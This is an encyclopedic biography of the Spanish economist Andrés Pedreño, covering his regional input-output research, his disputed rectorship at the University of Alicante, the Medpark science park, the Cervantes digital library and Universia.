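# Andrés Pedreño: economist, rector of the University of Alicante and writer on artificial intelligence

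## The economist and his career in outline

Andrés Pedreño Muñoz is a Spanish economist and a professor of applied economics at the University of Alicante. Early in his career he criticised the way Spain measured its regional economies. In the second half of the 1990s he was the university's rector, its elected head, and ran the public institution of some 30,000 students while in open conflict with the regional government that funded it. He then ran Universia, a network of Spanish and Latin American universities, and later founded technology companies in Alicante. Since about 2020 he has argued in books and articles that Europe, and Spain above all, regulates and worries about artificial intelligence (AI) more than it builds or uses it. He already had AI products to sell when he took up this cause.

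Pedreño is from Cartagena, in the neighbouring region of Murcia, and reached the top of his academic career in Alicante, according to *Crònica d'una immolació* (2000), an article in the Valencian weekly El Temps that openly takes his side. The dates of his later posts come from two biographical notes, UNO Magazine's *Andrés Pedreño* and *Andrés Pedreño Muñoz* on The Org, a site of professional profiles. The Rafael del Pino Foundation's *Chair in Science and Society* lists him on a committee of experts and confirms the professorship, the rectorship and the Universia post, but gives no dates.

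| Dates | Post | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|
| By 1993 | Full professor of applied economics, Alicante | He stood for rector that year, and only full professors could |
| 1994–2000 | Rector of the University of Alicante | El Temps |
| 2000–2004 | Chief executive of Universia | UNO Magazine |
| 2005–2014 | Director of the university's Institute of International Economics | The Org alone |
| From January 2019 | Founder of Torre Juana OST, a technology workspace in a historic tower in Alicante | The Org |
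| No dates in either note | Chairman of 1MillionBot, an Alicante company that makes AI assistants | UNO Magazine and The Org |

### Measuring a regional economy

Pedreño's early research was about a statistical tool, the input-output table. Such a table sets out, for one economy in one year, how much each industry sold to every other industry and how much went to final users such as households and foreign buyers. Here is a toy version with two industries and invented figures, in millions of pesetas:

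| | Bought by chemicals | Bought by footwear | Final demand | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by chemicals | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Sold by footwear | 5 | 10 | 185 | 200 |
| Wages, profits and imports | 85 | 130 | | |
| Total | 100 | 200 | | |

The first row shows that chemical firms sold 10 million pesetas of output to one another, 60 million to shoemakers (glue, plastic soles) and 30 million to final users. The footwear column shows what went into making 200 million pesetas' worth of shoes. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's total output gives a "technical coefficient". Footwear needs 60/200, or 0.30, pesetas of chemicals for every peseta of shoes.

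Economists use the coefficients to make predictions. If A is the grid of coefficients, f is final demand and x is total output, then x = Ax + f, because output has to cover what industries use up as well as what final users buy. Solving for x gives x = (I − A)⁻¹f. In the toy economy, one extra peseta of demand for shoes requires about 1.07 pesetas of additional footwear output and 0.36 of chemicals, a "multiplier" of 1.43. A regional planner can do the same calculation for a real economy with fifty-odd industries, but the result is only as accurate as the coefficients and assumes that they don't change.

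Economists can build a regional input-output table by asking firms what they bought and from whom. This survey method is expensive, so regional tables tended to be few and out of date. The cheaper way is to take an existing table, for the whole country or for an earlier year, and adjust it to match totals from the ordinary regional accounts. The best-known technique for this is RAS, which the economist Wassily Leontief suggested and Richard Stone developed.

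Suppose a statistician knows only four totals for a later year in the toy economy. Chemicals sold 84 to the two industries and bought 20 from them, while footwear sold 16 and bought 80. She multiplies the old first row (10 and 60) by 84/70 and the second (5 and 10) by 16/15 so that the rows match the sales totals. The columns now add up to 17.3 and 82.7 instead of 20 and 80, so she rescales them. This slightly changes the row totals, so she repeats both steps until the rows and columns fit. The grid settles at 14 and 70 in the first row and 6 and 10 in the second. In symbols the new grid is RXS, where X is the old grid, R holds the row multipliers and S the column multipliers. The new grid matches the totals by construction, but its individual cells are estimates, and they will be wrong wherever an industry changed its purchases in a way that a single multiplier per row and per column cannot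 capture.

Pedreño's article *Deducción de las tablas input-output* (1986), published in *Investigaciones Económicas*, compares survey and non-survey tables to assess how wrong the non-survey ones are in practice. The same comparison was at the core of his doctoral thesis, which he summarised in *Tablas input-output regionales* (1984). The province of Alicante already had a survey table. He used RAS to project the national table onto the province for the same year and compared the result with the survey table. He chose RAS because most of the international comparisons had found that it came closest to survey results.

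His verdict was favourable but guarded. The results tended "in principle" to reduce the expected differences, but applying the method properly was very demanding. The summary doesn't give the size of the remaining gap, so it supports little more than the direction of the effect.

Pedreño was at least as critical of the survey tables in his thesis. He found that Spanish regional tables used much the same list of industries regardless of what the region produced, and he called the treatment fairly improvised. To test whether this mattered, he compared a system of 57 industries with a condensed one of 20, looking only at the industries that were the same in both. Their multipliers still changed enough, in his view, to cast doubt on work that relied on condensed tables. He also objected that the tables were vague and inconsistent about imports, particularly about whether an imported input competed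 with a regional product or was something the region didn't make. These problems complicate his own test, because if the survey table is distorted, a gap between it and the RAS table could come from errors in either one.

A year later, in *La actualización de la matriz intersectorial de la economía andaluza*, Pedreño Muñoz and Sentana Ivañez (1985) criticised an official update of a survey table of western Andalusia. The Instituto de Desarrollo Regional, a regional development institute, had updated its 1973 table to 1975. By its own account, it had multiplied each row by a price index and each column by an index of output growth. Pedreño and Sentana pointed out that the output index cancels out when coefficients are computed, so the update allowed for no change in technology. They added that the price correction covered the seller's prices but not the buyer's.

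Then they checked whether the institute had used the method it described. If it had, the price index for a given industry should be the same when calculated from any column of the table. For industry 26, they got 0.96, 0.88 and 1.06 from three columns. They concluded that they did not know what method the institute had used.

Their replacement was a RAS update of all 55 industries, run on the university's Sperry-Univac computer. It took 40 rounds at the strictest of three tolerances. Despite the criticism, the new multipliers were close to the old ones. "Other manufactures" differed by almost 20 per cent, but that industry made up only 0.032 per cent of the region's value added. The only other differences above 1 per cent were in leather and footwear (1.85) and water distribution (1.02). On a second measure, of how much each industry's output responds when demand rises across all industries,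 the gap for transport and storage was larger, at 8.65 per cent.

So the institute's error did limited damage to the numbers that planners would use. The institute had already based a development model of the Guadalquivir valley on its table. The comparison could not show which of the two versions was more accurate, since neither was based on a survey of 1975. In these papers, Pedreño consistently wanted more use of inexpensive, imperfect data and more candour about how people had produced it. The statistics department of the Comunidad de Madrid made a similar point when introducing a bibliography of Spanish work on these tables, writing that a table's usefulness depends on the quality of its data and the soundness of the assumptions it inevitably contains.

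### Publications and honours

The total number of his publications is uncertain. A biographical note in UNO Magazine credits him with over fifty books and specialised publications in economics, but it is the only source for that figure. The research index EconPapers, in *Details about Andrés Pedreño*, lists only the 1986 article. It omits even the Andalusian paper, so it is a poor guide to his output. One book from his time as rector has a firm date. In a speech of February 1998 he announced that within two weeks he would present *Universidad: utopías y realidades* ("University: utopias and realities"), his attempt to explain his model of a university to the public.

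The honours need the same caution. UNO Magazine's biographical note lists an Eisenhower fellowship in 1988, an honorary doctorate from Nottingham Trent University in 1997 (misspelled "Trend") and a 2016 award for scientific merit from the Generalitat Valenciana, Valencia's regional government. The Org also lists the doctorate. Nothing in the list is implausible, but it rests on biographical notes like these rather than records from the bodies that would have made the awards.

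### Rector, 1994 to 2000

In the 1990s the rector of a Spanish public university was elected on campus but depended on government funding. The constitution gave universities the right to govern themselves within the law, and a national law of 1983 set out the rector's powers. At Alicante the rector was elected by the claustro, an assembly of staff and students. The magazine Campus, in *Alicante ha sido la primera Universidad en elegir su Claustro* (1986), reported that Alicante had been the first university to elect one. By 2001 the claustro had 250 seats, according to *La universidad, ante una nueva etapa* (2001) in the university's bulletin Saber: 150 for teaching staff, 65 for students, 30 for administrative staff and 5 for assistants and scholarship holders. Candidates had to be full-time full professors, of whom there were 112. A candidate with 126 votes won outright; otherwise, whoever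 had the most votes in a second round won. The term was four years. The Generalitat, the regional government in Valencia, had no vote in the election, but it approved the university's statutes, signed the decrees that appointed and removed rectors, and supplied the grant, which El Temps put at 7,080 million pesetas for 27,013 students in 1998.

Biographical notes date Pedreño's time as rector to 1993–2000 or 1994–2000, depending on whether they count from his election or from when he took office. He was elected in 1993, when Ramón Martín Mateo was stepping down. He ran against two professors from the medical faculty, Jesús Rodríguez Marín and Joaquín de Juan, and de Juan got six votes, according to Saber. Martín Mateo was still signing as rector on 30 September 1993, in a notice in the state gazette, the BOE (1993). According to El Temps, Pedreño took office in 1994.

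The gazette narrows this down a little. Francisco Ruiz Beviá signed as acting rector on 8 and 9 February 1994, according to the BOE (1994), and by 30 July Pedreño was signing as rector, according to another issue of the BOE (1994). The February signatures could date from a gap between two rectors, but they don't prove it, because deputies evidently signed for other reasons too. A different acting rector, Carlos Jiménez Piernas, signed appointments in late October, according to the BOE (1994), when Pedreño was certainly in office.

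Pedreño's speech on taking the oath for his second term, on 9 February 1998, is better evidence of when his first term began. In it he thanked colleagues for their help over "these last four years" (Universidad de Alicante, 1998). With a four-year term, this suggests that his first term began in early 1994, probably in February.

The end of the rectorship also has several dates. On 28 November 2000, while the Generalitat was blocking the science park he had planned beside the campus, Pedreño announced that he would resign on 22 December. The regional decree formally ending his tenure was not issued until 13 February 2001. The decree does not in itself indicate a dismissal, because a region issued one even when a rector left by choice. The Conselleria de Educación's *Decreto 14/2008, de 8 de febrero, del Consell* (2008), which removed a later Alicante rector, Ignacio Jiménez Raneda, states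 that he had asked to go. It was issued under a newer university law but has the same form. For most purposes, Pedreño's rectorship can be dated 1994–2000, although he was elected in 1993 and his tenure formally ended in 2001.

The decree led to the election of a new claustro in April and a new rector in May. Salvador Ordóñez, a geologist who had been one of Pedreño's vice-rectors and then acting rector after him, took the oath on 15 June 2001. The Universidad de Alicante (2001) describes the ceremony as deliberately plain.

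## Rector of Alicante: the dispute over faculties and the science park

For most of his time as rector, Pedreño was in conflict with Eduardo Zaplana of the conservative Partido Popular (PP), president of the Generalitat from 1995 to 2002. They clashed over a new university in Elche that took over Alicante's medical faculty, then over money, and finally over Medpark, the science park that Pedreño wanted beside the campus. Much of the detail comes from El Temps, which sided with Pedreño throughout, so its claims are more reliable where a court, an official document or another newspaper supports them.

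### The 1993 election and the plan for Elche

The two camps were already visible in the 1993 election for rector. According to El Temps, Pedreño won with the support of groups close to the Socialists and to Esquerra Unida, a party to their left, while the PP promoted Jesús Rodríguez Marín, a psychologist in the medical faculty. The third candidate, Joaquín de Juan, campaigned for a debate about what kind of university Alicante should be. Before the regional election of May 1995, Pedreño publicly backed a campaign for respect for the Valencian language and culture, which El Temps thought was enough to make Zaplana his enemy. Once in power, Zaplana put Rodríguez Marín in charge of planning the university in Elche and later made him its rector.

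The idea of a university in Elche predated the dispute. Aguiló Lucia's *Comunidad Valenciana*, a yearbook review of regional politics in 1996, described it as a long-standing demand of Valencian society and the universities, and the regional parliament had passed a resolution in favour. The Socialists had planned a campus there as an extension of Alicante. Pedreño did not object to Elche either. In a September 1996 interview with El Temps, *Un projecte sense consens crea recel*, he said that his team had been working on a third campus that could later become a university. In his account, the conflict began when the regional minister Fernando Villalonga announced that the government would transfer faculties whether or not they agreed. Alicante's school of optics, which had been open to moving, then changed its mind.

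Pedreño argued that medicine was one of the university's founding faculties and worked closely with other departments. It had its own campus in San Juan, so moving it would not relieve overcrowding on the main campus in San Vicente, and San Juan was closer to Alicante than to Elche. He also doubted that a new university could afford it, because medicine brought in less than 5 per cent of Alicante's income and accounted for more than 14 per cent of its costs. This last argument was awkward for him because, if the other faculties were subsidising medicine, Alicante stood to gain financially from losing it.

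The government also had a reasonable case. Times Higher Education's *War of new campus* (1996), written from outside the region, quoted the government's description of the project as a "decentralisation of education in the province" that would save students a 30-kilometre journey. Medicine was to be the core of a centre of scientific excellence. The government's planning report of June 1996 counted 29,376 students at Alicante and proposed about 25,000 for each university, with Elche taking some 4,000 from the existing ones. It treated medicine's separate campus as a reason to move the faculty, since the transfer would disrupt nothing in San Vicente.

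Some of the doctors wanted to leave the university. El Temps (2005) reported that members of the medical faculty had complained publicly of unfair treatment by the university and wanted more money for research. Pedreño denied the charge and produced comparative figures for other faculties. The medical faculty voted to leave by 179 to 146, a majority of 55 per cent, which was thin for such a step. The faculty had itself objected that nothing guaranteed better teaching. The university's governing board opposed the transfer, as did its student council, almost unanimously.

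### The ceremony of 4 October 1996

Zaplana came to the opening of Alicante's academic year with about a hundred municipal and regional officials from his party, expecting to preside. Pedreño refused to let him preside. Zaplana walked out and the officials followed him.

El Temps' *El Govern Zaplana, contra la universitat* (1998) and AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación's *Tras las huellas de Fernando Loaces* (2022) both date the walkout to 4 October 1996. The 2005 article in El Temps puts it in the autumn of 1997, which must be wrong, because Times Higher Education reported the walkout on 25 October 1996. The later date would make a protest against a bill look like defiance of a law already in force.

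It is less clear who had the right to preside. In *Ser universitat i no tenir padrí* (El Temps, March 1997), Milian wrote that protocol gave the chair to the rector, although rectors customarily ceded it. The magazine's article on the resignation in 2000 appears to say the opposite, that the law gave it to Zaplana. Neither article cites a specific rule. The later claim is somewhat more credible because it goes against Pedreño, whom the magazine was defending, but it isn't conclusive.

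At an extraordinary session of the regional parliament, Zaplana called the rector's behaviour the "most serious attack in recent years" on the autonomy of the Valencian government. Opposition members replied that he had brought his supporters as a "show of strength" and was reducing a broad issue to a personal conflict. A spokesman for the education department said more calmly that universities were free to organise their teaching and research, but that investment was a matter for the government. *Qui té por de la Universitat?* (Sebastià, 1996) reports that in the same weeks Zaplana told an audience at the Polytechnic University of Valencia that it was a mistake to use university autonomy "as a weapon" against the will of society. He was also in dispute with the university in Castellón over its statutes.

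Times Higher Education, which had no side in the dispute, reported that Zaplana had the support of the medical faculty's board, a minority of the students, local business people and his political allies. Pedreño had the support of most of the students and staff, the two main trade unions, the opposition parties and the conference of Spanish rectors. The president of the European rectors' conference, Josep Maria Bricall, also sent him a note of support on behalf of 625 universities, according to El Temps' April 1997 editorial *Segregació universitària*. Many rectors were more concerned about the precedent than about Alicante's medical faculty.

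### The law and the Constitutional Court

The PP had no absolute majority and needed the votes of Unió Valenciana, a regionalist party, which suggested postponing the decision on medicine for a couple of years. Unió Valenciana gave way, and parliament passed the law on 17 December 1996. The Socialists had opposed the bill but abstained at the last moment, under pressure from their own mayor of Elche. Only Esquerra Unida voted against.

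The law created Miguel Hernández University and transferred to it Alicante's medical faculty, statistics diploma and neuroscience institute. El Temps later listed optics and biology as well, but the government had dropped both before the vote. The new university also took a school in Orihuela from the Polytechnic University of Valencia, whose rector was on good terms with Zaplana. Punishing Alicante therefore can't have been the law's whole purpose, though Orihuela is at least much nearer to Elche, where the new university is based, than to Valencia.

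The regional education minister, Marcela Miró, accused Pedreño of politicising the university out of a desire for prominence. At the laying of the first stone in Elche in May 1997, Zaplana warned that anyone who wanted to prolong the controversy would get no cooperation from him or his government.

Alicante's lawsuit in the regional high court failed within months. A separate challenge by 119 Socialist members of the national parliament went to the Constitutional Court, which took eight years to decide it. Its judgment of 3 March 2005, published in the BOE (2005), favoured the government on every point.

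The deputies accepted that a region could create universities but objected to the removal of faculties without an objective reason, which they said violated university autonomy and the constitutional ban on arbitrary laws. The court answered that autonomy exists to protect academic freedom and gives a university no right to keep any particular faculty. It had said the same in 1990, when the Canary Islands redistributed faculties between their two universities. It held that a law is arbitrary only if it discriminates or lacks any rational explanation. The court considered evening out student numbers a rational aim, so it did not examine the government's motives further. It declined to rule on the claim that the government was punishing a dissenting university, because the deputies had offered no argument for it.

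They had also relied on the opposition of expert bodies. The court corrected this point, which El Temps repeated for years. An academic committee of the Consejo de Universidades, the national council of universities, had opposed the transfer, but the committee with the legal authority to report on new universities had given a favourable opinion.

Consultation was the government's weakest point. Regional law-makers had not consulted Alicante's social council, the body that represents society in the university. The deputies argued that losing a faculty amounted to abolishing it, which by law required a proposal from the council. The court disagreed, because the faculty would go on teaching under another university, but said that consulting the council would have been "very advisable".

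Four of the twelve judges wrote or joined separate opinions, and three of them sided with Alicante on the substance. Pascual Sala would have struck down the transfer. He wrote that overcrowding was a good reason to create a university, but looked more like a pretext for taking a working medical faculty from another one. Pablo Pérez Tremps, joined by Elisa Pérez Vera, thought that the deputies had failed to prove in time that they had agreed to sue. But once the court had admitted the case, he thought it should have ruled for them, because nobody had heard Alicante. Eugeni Gay objected only to the admission of the case.

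Later figures do not support the reasoning about student numbers, since Alicante did not shrink after the transfer. A campus plan that the Universidad de Alicante (2000) promoted lists 29,833 students for 1999–2000, without medicine, which is slightly more than the government had counted in 1996 and well above its target of 25,000. Numbers might have risen further without Elche.

### Who got how much

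In 1996 the government had planned to spend 25,000 million pesetas on Elche over five years. Pedreño called this "serious and incomprehensible discrimination" at a time of cuts. In February 1997 Miró offered Alicante 500 million pesetas for building works, a tenth of what it had asked for.

Milian compared subsidies per student for 1997 and concluded that Zaplana was punishing his critics. The Polytechnic received 287,235 pesetas per student, while Alicante and the University of Valencia were below the Spanish average. But Castellón, which was fighting Zaplana at the time, received the most, 317,843 pesetas. Milian said this was because Castellón was the youngest university and was still building its campus. The government made the same argument about Elche.

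The figures for 1998 show a much larger gap:

| | Alicante | Elche |
|---|---|---|
| Regional subsidy (pesetas) | 7,080 million | 3,479 million |
| Students | 27,013 | about 4,000 |
| Subsidy per student (pesetas) | about 262,000 | about 870,000 |

El Temps reported that Elche received more than 960,000 pesetas per student, which would imply only about 3,600 students. Depending on the figure used, Elche received between 3.3 and 3.7 times as much per student as Alicante. The magazine reported that the usual funding formula would have given Elche about 1,500 million pesetas, so nearly 2,000 million of its subsidy was extra. That sum would have raised the subsidy per student at Alicante by more than a quarter.

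Start-up costs could justify some of Elche's premium, because a new university has to pay for administration, libraries and laboratories before it has many students. Elche had also inherited medicine, which by Pedreño's own account cost far more than it brought in. But 76 per cent of its students were on the existing campuses in San Juan and Orihuela, so much of the university was not new. Whether the premium needed to be this large is hard to say without Elche's accounts.

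It is also unclear who compiled the numbers. El Temps attributed them to an economic report for 1998 by the rectorate of "this university", in a passage about Elche. Read literally, that means Elche's own rectorate, which would then be admitting to a subsidy that benefited it. But the numbers could equally have come from Pedreño's office, since the comparison served Alicante's cause so well.

Pedreño made a stronger claim in his speech of 9 February 1998, a few weeks after the claustro had re-elected him with no votes against. He said that Alicante had ten times as many students as Miguel Hernández University in Elche, and that the two would approve similar budgets that year. He exaggerated the difference in student numbers, since Alicante had about seven times as many. He may have been right about the budgets. Alicante received twice the subsidy, but budgets also cover investment. Elche's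 five-year plan averaged 5,000 million pesetas a year, and adding that to its subsidy would bring it level with Alicante or above it.

In the rest of the speech, according to the text kept by the Universidad de Alicante, Pedreño both complained and offered to cooperate. He said the university had waited four months for an answer about flood repairs and had not yet received 2,000 million pesetas that its social council had approved. He asked for equal treatment and said he was confident the government would provide it. There was some reason for hope, because the region and its universities had agreed on a plan that let the universities borrow from banks with a regional guarantee.

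### Medpark

In the same speech Pedreño announced a science park that would become the best in the European Mediterranean, "without public investment". The project grew, and in 2000 El Temps' *La ciència de la pressió política* put the planned investment at 70,000 million pesetas (about €421 million), ten times Alicante's regional subsidy for 1998. The investment now included European Union funds. Companies would use the university's laboratories in person or remotely, alongside teaching and research. The park needed more than a million square metres, while the plan for the existing campus covered 882,900. El Temps named NASA among the expected tenants but cited no agreement.

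By that summer the university had bought part of the land and had two buildings under construction. A vice-rector, José Carlos Rovira, said that the regional parliament had passed a resolution supporting the park. Seva Román (2001) recorded in *MedPark de la Universidad de Alicante (San Vicente del Raspeig)* that a regional ministry had authorised archaeological work for the site on 12 April 2000.

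Two regional departments then stopped the science park. The park required a "special plan", a document that sets what may be built on a defined piece of land, and the planning department ruled that the national university law gave universities no power to process one. The education department declared the project void on the same ground. It also considered the involvement of companies improper and thought it unreasonable to attach a science park to only one of the province's two universities. It ordered an inquiry into the land purchases, but El Temps reported no findings from it.

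The university appealed on 25 August 2000. It argued that article 37 of the regional planning law allowed any public administration, including the university, to promote a special plan for teaching and research facilities. Rovira complained that both departments had denied responsibility for handling such a project and that neither would say who was responsible. He called the appeal a gesture that the university might withdraw, since it wanted a settlement.

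The University of Alicante's existing campus had a special plan, which the town council of San Vicente had processed and the regional planning authorities had approved in 1995 and 1996. In June 2000 the university promoted an amendment to that plan, with Pedreño named as its representative. It was therefore normal for the university to promote a plan, but other bodies had processed and approved it. If the university tried to do both itself for Medpark, the government's legal objection was a serious one. A willing government could have helped to fix this fault, however, by sending the plan through a town council. The objections to companies and to favouring one university concerned policy, and they suggest that the government did not want this park in any legal form.

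Pedreño offered a revised plan that moved the park closer to the city of Alicante, without success. On 28 November 2000 he announced his resignation. According to El Temps, he hoped Zaplana would let the project go ahead without him. The education minister, Manuel Tarancón, answered that nothing would change, because the park exceeded the university's powers "whoever its rector may be".

Some people on campus wanted a change of approach. Saber listed resuming relations with institutions and businesses among the next rector's tasks. One early candidate, Francisco Ruiz Beviá, promised austerity and more attention to daily management than to grand projects, but he soon withdrew. Relations with the government eased under the new rector, Salvador Ordóñez, and eased further when Zaplana left for Madrid, but Medpark was not revived.

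Alicante eventually got a science park. The university founded it in 2010, according to *Parque Científico de Alicante*, a profile by IASP, the international association of science parks. The *Resolución de 29 de agosto de 2023* (2023), in the Diari Oficial de la Generalitat Valenciana, shows that a special plan of 2011 extended the campus into the municipality of Alicante to make room for the park, and that the site works were approved in 2016. A main building opened on 18 October 2023 with a regional official present, according to AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación's *La UA inaugura el edificio Parque Científico de Alicante* (2023). APTE, the Spanish science parks' association, counts about 50 companies and more than 600 employees in its own *Parque Científico de Alicante* profile.

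This project is far smaller than Medpark and came a decade after the resignation that was meant to unblock the original. However, the same official record describes a proposal, this time promoted by the city council, to enlarge the site to 901,641 square metres, not far short of what Pedreño wanted.

### Medicine returns to Alicante

Even the people who had pushed for the transfer of medicine disagreed about it. Jaime Merchán, one of its main backers, became a vice-rector at Elche, resigned in 1999 and later admitted that the move had not met the faculty's expectations. Rodríguez Marín maintained in 2005 that Elche could not have reached its position in any other way. By 2019 Miguel Hernández University was a substantial institution with 14,982 students, though short of the 20,000 once forecast.

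In April 2022 the Generalitat, by then under the Socialist Ximo Puig, authorised Alicante to open a medical degree of its own. Valencia Plaza's *Las razones para implantar Medicina en la UA* (2022) set out the government's reasons. The province of Alicante had 130 places to study medicine and more than a thousand students who put it as their first choice, while the less populous province of Castellón had 150 places. Over half of the doctors in the regional health service were older than 50. Elche called the decision political and said it would have been cheaper to expand the existing faculty in San Juan. The government replied that it had no official record of such a request from Elche.

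The university in Elche challenged Alicante's new medical degree in court. Judges refused to suspend the degree while they considered the case, and the university then brought a further challenge alleging administrative irregularities, according to La Veu del País Valencià's *La UMH presenta un contenciós contra la UA* (2023). Elche's rector, Juan José Ruiz, called the new degree "madness" and claimed it would cost twelve times as much as adding 90 places at Elche. The challenge was still undecided in July 2023, and Alicante was due to start teaching medicine that September.

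## The digital library, Universia and the technology ventures

While Medpark stalled, another of Pedreño's projects as rector went ahead, largely because it did not need the Generalitat's permission or money. In late July 1999 the University of Alicante opened the Biblioteca Virtual Miguel de Cervantes, a free online library of Hispanic literature and history. It started with more than 2,000 works by 400 writers, from Cervantes and Lope de Vega to the Uruguayan poet Mario Benedetti, according to InternetNews' *Spain Launches Virtual Library* (1999). Project Gutenberg and a few American universities had already put books online, mainly in English and French, but Wikipedia would not launch for another two years, or Google Books for another five.

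### Who founded the library

Banco Santander Central Hispano, then Spain's biggest bank, paid for the digital library. Pedreño wrote in *The Miguel Cervantes Digital Library*, an abstract for a Glasgow conference in July 2000, that the bank provided "complete sponsorship" and the university supplied the academic expertise, technology and workforce. Fresnillo Núñez and Rubio Cremades, in *Benito Pérez Galdós y la Biblioteca Virtual*, describe the early funding as exclusively private and name a second donor, the Fundación Marcelino Botín. That is probably right about the cash, but it leaves out the value of the public university staff's knowledge and working time. El Temps counted the library among the "big plays" with which Pedreño got round the regional government's squeeze on his budget.

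Pedreño is often called the library's founder, for example in *Futuro de la Universidad, globalización y competitividad de conocimiento* (2014), the Universidad de Murcia's programme for a lecture he gave. People who worked on the library have described its origins differently. José Carlos Rovira, the vice-rector who defended Medpark, was its first academic director. Rovira Soler and Rovira-Collado (2019) wrote in *La literatura en español en internet*, a twentieth-anniversary history, that the University of Alicante designed the project "with Andrés Pedreño at its head" and that the bank and the Botín foundation sponsored it. (In the Spanish, "its" could refer to the project or to the university.) Guijarro and Bia (2002), two members of the technical and library staff, called it a joint initiative of the three institutions in *Biblioteca Virtual Miguel de Cervantes*.

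The library got its own foundation on 20 December 2000, two days before Pedreño's resignation as rector was due to take effect. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Orden de 3 de septiembre de 2001* (2001) lists three founders: a university-owned company for international relations, an investment company called Cántabro Catalana de Inversiones, and the Botín foundation. They endowed the new foundation with 30 million pesetas, about €180,000. Pedreño was not legally a founder, but he had a seat on the first board because he was rector, just as Emilio Botín had one because he chaired the bank. The university, which did the work, and the sponsors, the bank and the Botín foundation, each held seven of the 14 seats.

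Credit for the research is a similar case. The Glasgow abstract listed only Pedreño as author, but the journal article that followed listed the computer scientist Alejandro Bia first. A note under the abstract of Bia and Pedreño (2006), in *The Miguel de Cervantes Digital Library*, credits Bia alone with writing it. The note appeared on a blog with nearly the same name as Pedreño's 1998 book, so Pedreño probably made the correction himself.

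Pedreño can reasonably be called the library's founder, because he launched it as rector and brought the university and the bank together. The term would be misleading if it suggested that he built the library himself, since by 2002 it had about 100 people on contract in production alone.

### From a printed page to marked-up text

*Technical aspects of the production process of digital books* (Bia, 2001) describes the work of those people. Librarians first chose a title and found a copy, sometimes from a private collector. They catalogued it and gave it a permanent code, which appeared in the name of every file for the book. Operators scanned the pages, and optical character recognition (OCR) software turned the images into text. The library kept the images for future projects.

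OCR makes mistakes, especially on old books. Ordinary spell-checkers are of little use on medieval texts because they flag correct old spellings as errors. So after an automatic clean-up, specialists in literature, history or linguistics corrected both the software's errors and misprints in the original, sometimes by comparing editions. Bia preferred to have one person correct a whole book and then mark it up, because by then that person knew it well.

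Marking up a text means adding labels that record what each part of it is. A reader of a printed play can tell speakers' names, verse and stage directions apart by the layout and italics, but a plain text file contains only the characters. The library's staff labelled these parts in XML, a general-purpose markup language, following the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), an international standard for scholarly texts. Bia's team wrote programs that used the styles in a word-processor file to infer where headings, paragraphs and divisions began. The programs produced an almost valid document, which a person then corrected and completed.

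The expensive human work ended there, and another program turned the finished file into web pages. Changing the template changed the book's appearance for, say, the Catalan portal. If a new format appeared, the library could generate it from the same files without correcting the book again. The labels also allowed more precise searches, such as for a word only where it occurs in verse.

A printed volume of complete works could become several digital books, so the library's statistics show more works online than scanned volumes.

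### Targets, holdings and use

The library grew more slowly than its creators had promised. At the launch they planned to have some 30,000 works online within three years, and by December 2000 they were aiming for about 50,000, with no deadline. But Bia counted 4,000 digital books in 2001. WordDisk's *Cervantes Virtual*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weak source, puts the total at over 22,000 works by 2005–2006. If that is correct, the library was still well short of its first target after six years.

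Rovira Soler and Rovira-Collado suggested in 2019 that the library held 90 per cent of the set reading up to the nineteenth century for a degree in Spanish or Latin American literature. This is an estimate by two people close to the project, but they teach the subject. Coverage may be a better measure of the library than the number of files, since a student would care more about it.

The figures for use need some decoding, because "requests", "accesses" and "visitors" do not mean the same thing:

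| Period | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First week, 1999 | Almost 500,000 requests | InternetNews |
| Year to April 2002 | Over 100 million requests, about 300,000 a day | Guijarro and Bia |
| First nine years, to 2008 | Almost 600 million accesses | Rovira Soler and Rovira-Collado |
| 2010 | Over 160 million accesses a year; 440,000 pages a day | Rovira Soler and Rovira-Collado |

The "accesses" in the 2010 figures were page views, since 440,000 pages a day for 365 days comes to 160.6 million, and the number of readers was much smaller. *El príncipe Felipe entrega un premio a la Biblioteca Virtual de Alicante*, a report by Moltó, has the same problem. It gives the site 10.5 million visitors in October 2005 but only 245,000 consultations a day, or about 7.6 million in the month, and visitors can hardly outnumber consultations. Moltó's other figure, that 78 per cent of the visitors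 were in the Americas, is more informative because the library had set out to reach Latin America.

Recent figures for use of the site are scarce. The Biblioteca Histórica Municipal, a historical library in Madrid, has its own portal there, and its annual report, *Memoria 2025*, records 7,117 page views of its works on the site in 2024 and 6,491 in 2025. These figures cover one specialised collection, so they are a poor guide to use of the whole site.

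The library is still running a quarter of a century after its founding rector left, and other institutions have given it awards for much later work. It won a Stanford University prize for innovation in research libraries in 2013 and, according to datos.gob.es' *Biblioteca Virtual Miguel de Cervantes*, the first of the Spanish government's Aporta awards, for making its collections easy to reuse. It is the project of Pedreño's whose achievements are best documented by sources other than his own.

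### Universia

Pedreño's next job, also financed by Santander, was at Universia, a web portal for students and staff at Spanish, Portuguese and Latin American universities. It began in Spain on 9 July 2000, according to Diario UACh's *Universia Chile celebra su quinto aniversario*. The bank had spent about $60 million on it by early 2002, EFE reported in *Biggest Spanish-Language University Portal Launched In Mexico* (2002). The portal offered news, email, job advertisements, research information and a calendar of university events when many universities had little of this online.

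Universia was set up as a company, Portal Universia, S.A., with universities among its shareholders. Emilio Botín promised that once it made a profit, the bank's share would go back into the portal and the universities. The Universidad de Cantabria's presentation *Contenidos de Universia para Universitarios* (2005) describes a separate Universia company in each country, with the universities participating on equal terms and the bank acting as patron and guaranteeing professional management. This gave the universities a stake, but they depended on one sponsor, which had an obvious commercial interest in millions of future graduates.

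Pedreño was chief executive from 2000 to 2004, when the portal spread quickly through Latin America. Chile joined in March 2001 with 34 universities. By the Mexican launch in February 2002 there were also sites in Puerto Rico, Argentina, Peru and Venezuela, and 156 Mexican institutions had signed up, which together had 73 per cent of the country's students. The plan then was to link more than 400 institutions in ten countries. In September 2005, a year or so after Pedreño left, the network had 843 universities.

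It is difficult to say how much of this was his doing. The bank had the money and the contacts, and Botín presented the project in Mexico; EFE's report doesn't mention Pedreño. Membership also doesn't show how much people used the portal. EFE reported that more than 80 per cent of the university population in the participating countries had visited it, but gave no source for the figure, and one visit would have been enough to count.

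There is no good evidence that Universia became the profitable business Botín had described. In May 2014 its shareholders voted to reduce its capital and to raise €1.15 million by issuing new shares, according to the Boletín Oficial del Registro Mercantil's *Anuncio de ampliación y reducción de capital* (2014). Pedreño had left ten years earlier, so the vote is better evidence about the business model than about his management.

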